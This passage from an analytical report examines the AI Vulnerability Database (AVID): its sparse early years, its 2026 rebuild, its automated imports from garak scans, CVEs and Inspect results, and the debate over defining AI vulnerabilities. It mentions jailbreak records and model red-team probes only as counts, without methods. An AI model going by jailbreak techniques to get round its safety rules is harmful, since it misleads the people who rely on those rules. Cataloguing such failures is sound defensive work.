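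The database was hardly more active in 2025. Two of that year's 25 reports date from 17 January and the other 23 from a single day in May. The May reports are all results from Inspect, an open-source testing framework developed by the UK's AI Security Institute.

Identifiers don't show exactly when people did the work. Ten numbers are missing from the 2025 sequence, so AVID may have skipped some numbers or withdrawn some records, and it could also have withdrawn records from 2024. Some flaws also entered the database long after their discovery. Three reports with 2026 numbers have dates in 2024. The public change history on GitHub could show when each record appeared.

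Much of AVID's early growth, well before 2026, also relied on other people's curation, but on a much smaller scale. Its older documentation has instructions for importing case studies from MITRE ATLAS and entries from the CVE list, and the example of a CVE import is ProofPoint Evasion, one of the 2023 vulnerabilities. Most of the other titles from that year match case studies in ATLAS or incidents in the AI Incident Database.

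### The 2026 rebuild

In March 2026 Majumdar announced 277 new reports and a narrower scope. AVID had accepted failures of any AI system, but it now covers only general-purpose AI, by which he meant generative models, the assistants and interfaces that companies sell access to, the tools developers build with, and finished applications and agents. AVID kept its older records as "legacy entries", so the database still includes failures of predictive policing programs and warehouse robots, but a new report about either would probably be out of scope.

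Majumdar did not list the 277 reports, but one combination of records adds up to exactly 277: 58 software flaws with CVE numbers, 66 jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safety rules), 88 results from one garak scan, 34 flaws in the agent software OpenClaw, and 31 flaws that seem to come from Wiz, Mindgard and The Browser Company. The match could be a coincidence, because this combination leaves out the Inspect results that Majumdar also mentioned.

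If the match is right, the other 430 reports from 2026 all came from running garak and Inspect on more models, and all date from between 10 and 17 March. AVID would also have kept Majumdar's promise of "one release every 1-2 weeks" at first. No later copy of the listing has turned up, so it is unknown whether AVID kept this pace for the rest of the year.

### How software does a curator's work

A curator working by hand has to find a failure, read the evidence, fill in the fields and choose the categories. AVID's toolkit for programmers, avidtools, now does much of this with connectors, which convert outside data into AVID's format. For a CVE, a volunteer supplies the number and the connector fetches the details from the National Vulnerability Database, which NIST maintains. Other connectors convert the output of garak and Inspect. The newest connector uses an AI agent to read a web page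 and draft a report from it.

The 707 reports from 2026 show how far AVID has come to depend on these tools.

| Kind of record | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| garak scans of six models | 511 | 72% |
| Software flaws with a CVE number | 93 | 13% |
| Jailbreaks, apparently from Mozilla's bug bounty programme 0DIN | 66 | 9% |
| Other flaws in AI products | 30 | 4% |
| Inspect benchmark results | 7 | 1% |

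(One of the 30 other flaws is in a product made by Vijil, the company Majumdar co-founded. This is a small piece of evidence that AVID does not spare its leaders' employers.)

A garak scan sends a model groups of test prompts, called probes, and automatic detectors check the answers. AVID publishes a separate report for each probe, so one scan can add dozens of reports to the total. The scan of Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 88 reports, numbered AVID-2026-R0125 to R0213 with R0201 missing. Four other models have 88 reports each, and a sixth has 71. Counting each scan as one record would reduce the 2026 total from 707 to 202.

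The amount of evidence behind the 88 reports varies greatly. AVID (2026) recorded 256 attempts for R0199, of which Kimi passed 227 (88.7%), but only two for R0212, both failures. If the attempts are independent, the margin of error on the first result is about four percentage points either way. The second result is very weak evidence, because a model that normally passed three times out of four would still fail twice in a row one time in 16.

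Some reports record no failure. In R0132, AVID (2026) recorded three passes out of three for Kimi from both detectors. This is hard to reconcile with AVID's definition of a report as an occurrence of a failure, although AVID labels all 511 garak results as measurements, which need not cross any threshold. The only reports in the database classed as detections are still the five from 2022.

There are also signs that nobody reads every record closely. For R0159, AVID (2026) described a test for ethnic slurs, but the detector looks for software product keys. A template or a language model probably wrote the description. Four of the CVE reports are titled with only the word "Vulnerability" and the CVE number. Another, R0043, concerns Vision Builder AI, a program for checking products in factories. The "AI" in its name stands for "automated inspection". The security flaw is real, but it has little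 to do with general-purpose AI.

These mistakes would cost little to fix, and the scans are still useful. Kimi and four other models went through the same 88 probes, so a developer choosing between them can compare the results without paying to run the tests. But the 88 reports on one model are not all separate discoveries, and they don't show whether anybody suffered harm, how serious a failure would be in a real product, or whether the company fixed it. Somebody has to research and record that, and the connectors have not made this work much cheaper.

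### Was money the limit?

ARVA is not known to have blamed the database's slow growth on a lack of money. The remark about having "no deep pockets" comes from a post celebrating how much volunteers had achieved in a year. It is good evidence that the group had little money, but it doesn't show what the shortage prevented.

The claim that a lack of money held the database back is therefore an inference from how ARVA worked. Volunteers ran the database, and the known grants were for research and community participation. Even AVID's appeal for donations did not mention the routine work of adding and checking records. With no known budget for that work, volunteers had to fit it in alongside everything else they wanted to do.

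The timing supports the idea that a lack of money held the database back, but imperfectly. The grants arrived in May and June 2023, just after the database had stopped growing, and the volunteers then spent much of their time on workshops, red teaming and policy. Money for other purposes may have drawn people away from the database, or they may simply have found the other work more interesting.

A shortage of software is a less convincing explanation. In July 2023 AVID announced a connection with garak that would let users share the scanner's findings, but the first garak results in the listing date from February 2026. Volunteers also kept working on the tools. *avidtools*, a page on the Python software repository piwheels, lists new versions of the toolkit from July and October 2023, March 2024 and June 2025. AVID's *Tools for vulnerability discovery* describes BiasAware, a volunteer-built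 app that tests datasets for gender bias and produces reports ready for submission. No title in the listing suggests that AVID ever published a BiasAware report.

So AVID had ways to produce records during the empty years, but apparently few people were turning the results into entries. A paid editor, even part-time, could have helped a lot. This is the best argument that money mattered, but it is an inference, because AVID has not published how many submissions it received or how many were waiting for review. If it received very few, an editor would have had to go looking for material.

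The long submission form may be one reason for a lack of material. Majumdar did not say how many people gave up because of it, so its effect on growth is also inferred. The form cannot be the only reason, since AVID's own volunteers could add records through GitHub from the first release.

The change of scope probably helped the database grow in 2026, although Majumdar justified it by where failures now occur, not by the volunteers' workload. The old scope ranged from malware detectors to the software New York used to rate teachers, and each kind of failure needed different expertise. General-purpose AI is easier to cover in bulk because scanners can send the same questions to any language model.

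### The dispute over what counts as a vulnerability

Majumdar's reason for pausing new vulnerability records, the lack of an agreed definition, is the only explanation for missing records that AVID has documented.

In ordinary software, a vulnerability usually belongs to a particular product and version, and the developer can fix it and announce the fix. Failures of AI models are often a matter of degree. Kimi failed about one attempt in nine on the test in R0199, and there is no accepted rule for how often a model must fail before the weakness counts as a vulnerability. Vulnerabilities are also difficult to count, because many of the jailbreak reports cover several models, and each report could describe one vulnerability or several.

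People also disagree about failures that involve no attacker, such as the biases and poor-quality datasets that AVID counts as vulnerabilities. A security team might consider these serious but not call them vulnerabilities, because nobody is exploiting them and no patch will remove them. The label matters in practice because companies have established procedures for receiving reports of security flaws. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), a study of 264 companies, describes it as uncertain whether these procedures can be adapted to flaws specific to AI.

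AVID's caution seems reasonable, but it doesn't fully explain the gaps in the database. The listing contains no vulnerabilities from after 2023, so AVID had stopped adding them more than two years before Majumdar announced the pause. The dispute over the definition also doesn't explain the lack of reports in 2024, because a report needs only evidence of one failure, and AVID has been publishing hundreds of them while the definition remains unsettled.

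### Overlap with the CVE system

The 93 reports with CVE numbers describe flaws that were already on a public list. AVID assigns these flaws its own categories and lists them alongside other AI failures. But only 26 of the reports have CVE numbers from 2025, while *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by the security company Trend Micro, counts 2,130 AI-related CVEs for that year. Trend Micro's definition is broad and includes older machine-learning software, but even so, AVID is not a reliable source for a complete list of security flaws in AI software.

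The overlap may also have reduced submissions. Somebody who finds a flaw in an AI tool can request a CVE number, which software companies already track, and then has little reason to report the flaw to AVID too. No document confirms this, but it would help explain why AVID imports so many records of this type instead of receiving them from the people who found the flaws.

AVID has more to offer on failures that the CVE system was not designed for, such as bias. Yet only seven of the 707 reports from 2026 are results from bias benchmarks, though some of garak's probes also test for abusive language. Automated importing favours material that other people have already put into a convenient format, so without paid staff AVID will probably keep growing fastest where it is least needed.

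### Comparison with the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database's incident numbers had passed 1,690 by September 2026. A year earlier, *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* used 1,130 of its entries, which suggests the database grew by roughly 560 incidents in a year or slightly more. AVID added 707 reports in less than three months.

The two totals measure different things. The AI Incident Database counts events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, and it groups all the news articles about one event under a single number. AVID splits the results of a scan, which is one test session, into dozens of reports. The Kimi scan adds 88 to AVID's total but would add nothing to the AI Incident Database's, because nobody was harmed. A fatal crash reported worldwide would count as one incident in the AI Incident Database and might fall outside AVID's present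 scope.

The steadier growth of the AI Incident Database is some evidence that money helps, since its parent organisation has received at least $650,000 in known grants, much of it for upkeep. But its editors also rely on journalists to find and describe many of the incidents, and ARVA could not do the same even with a grant, because few people outside the field write about a language model that fails a test.
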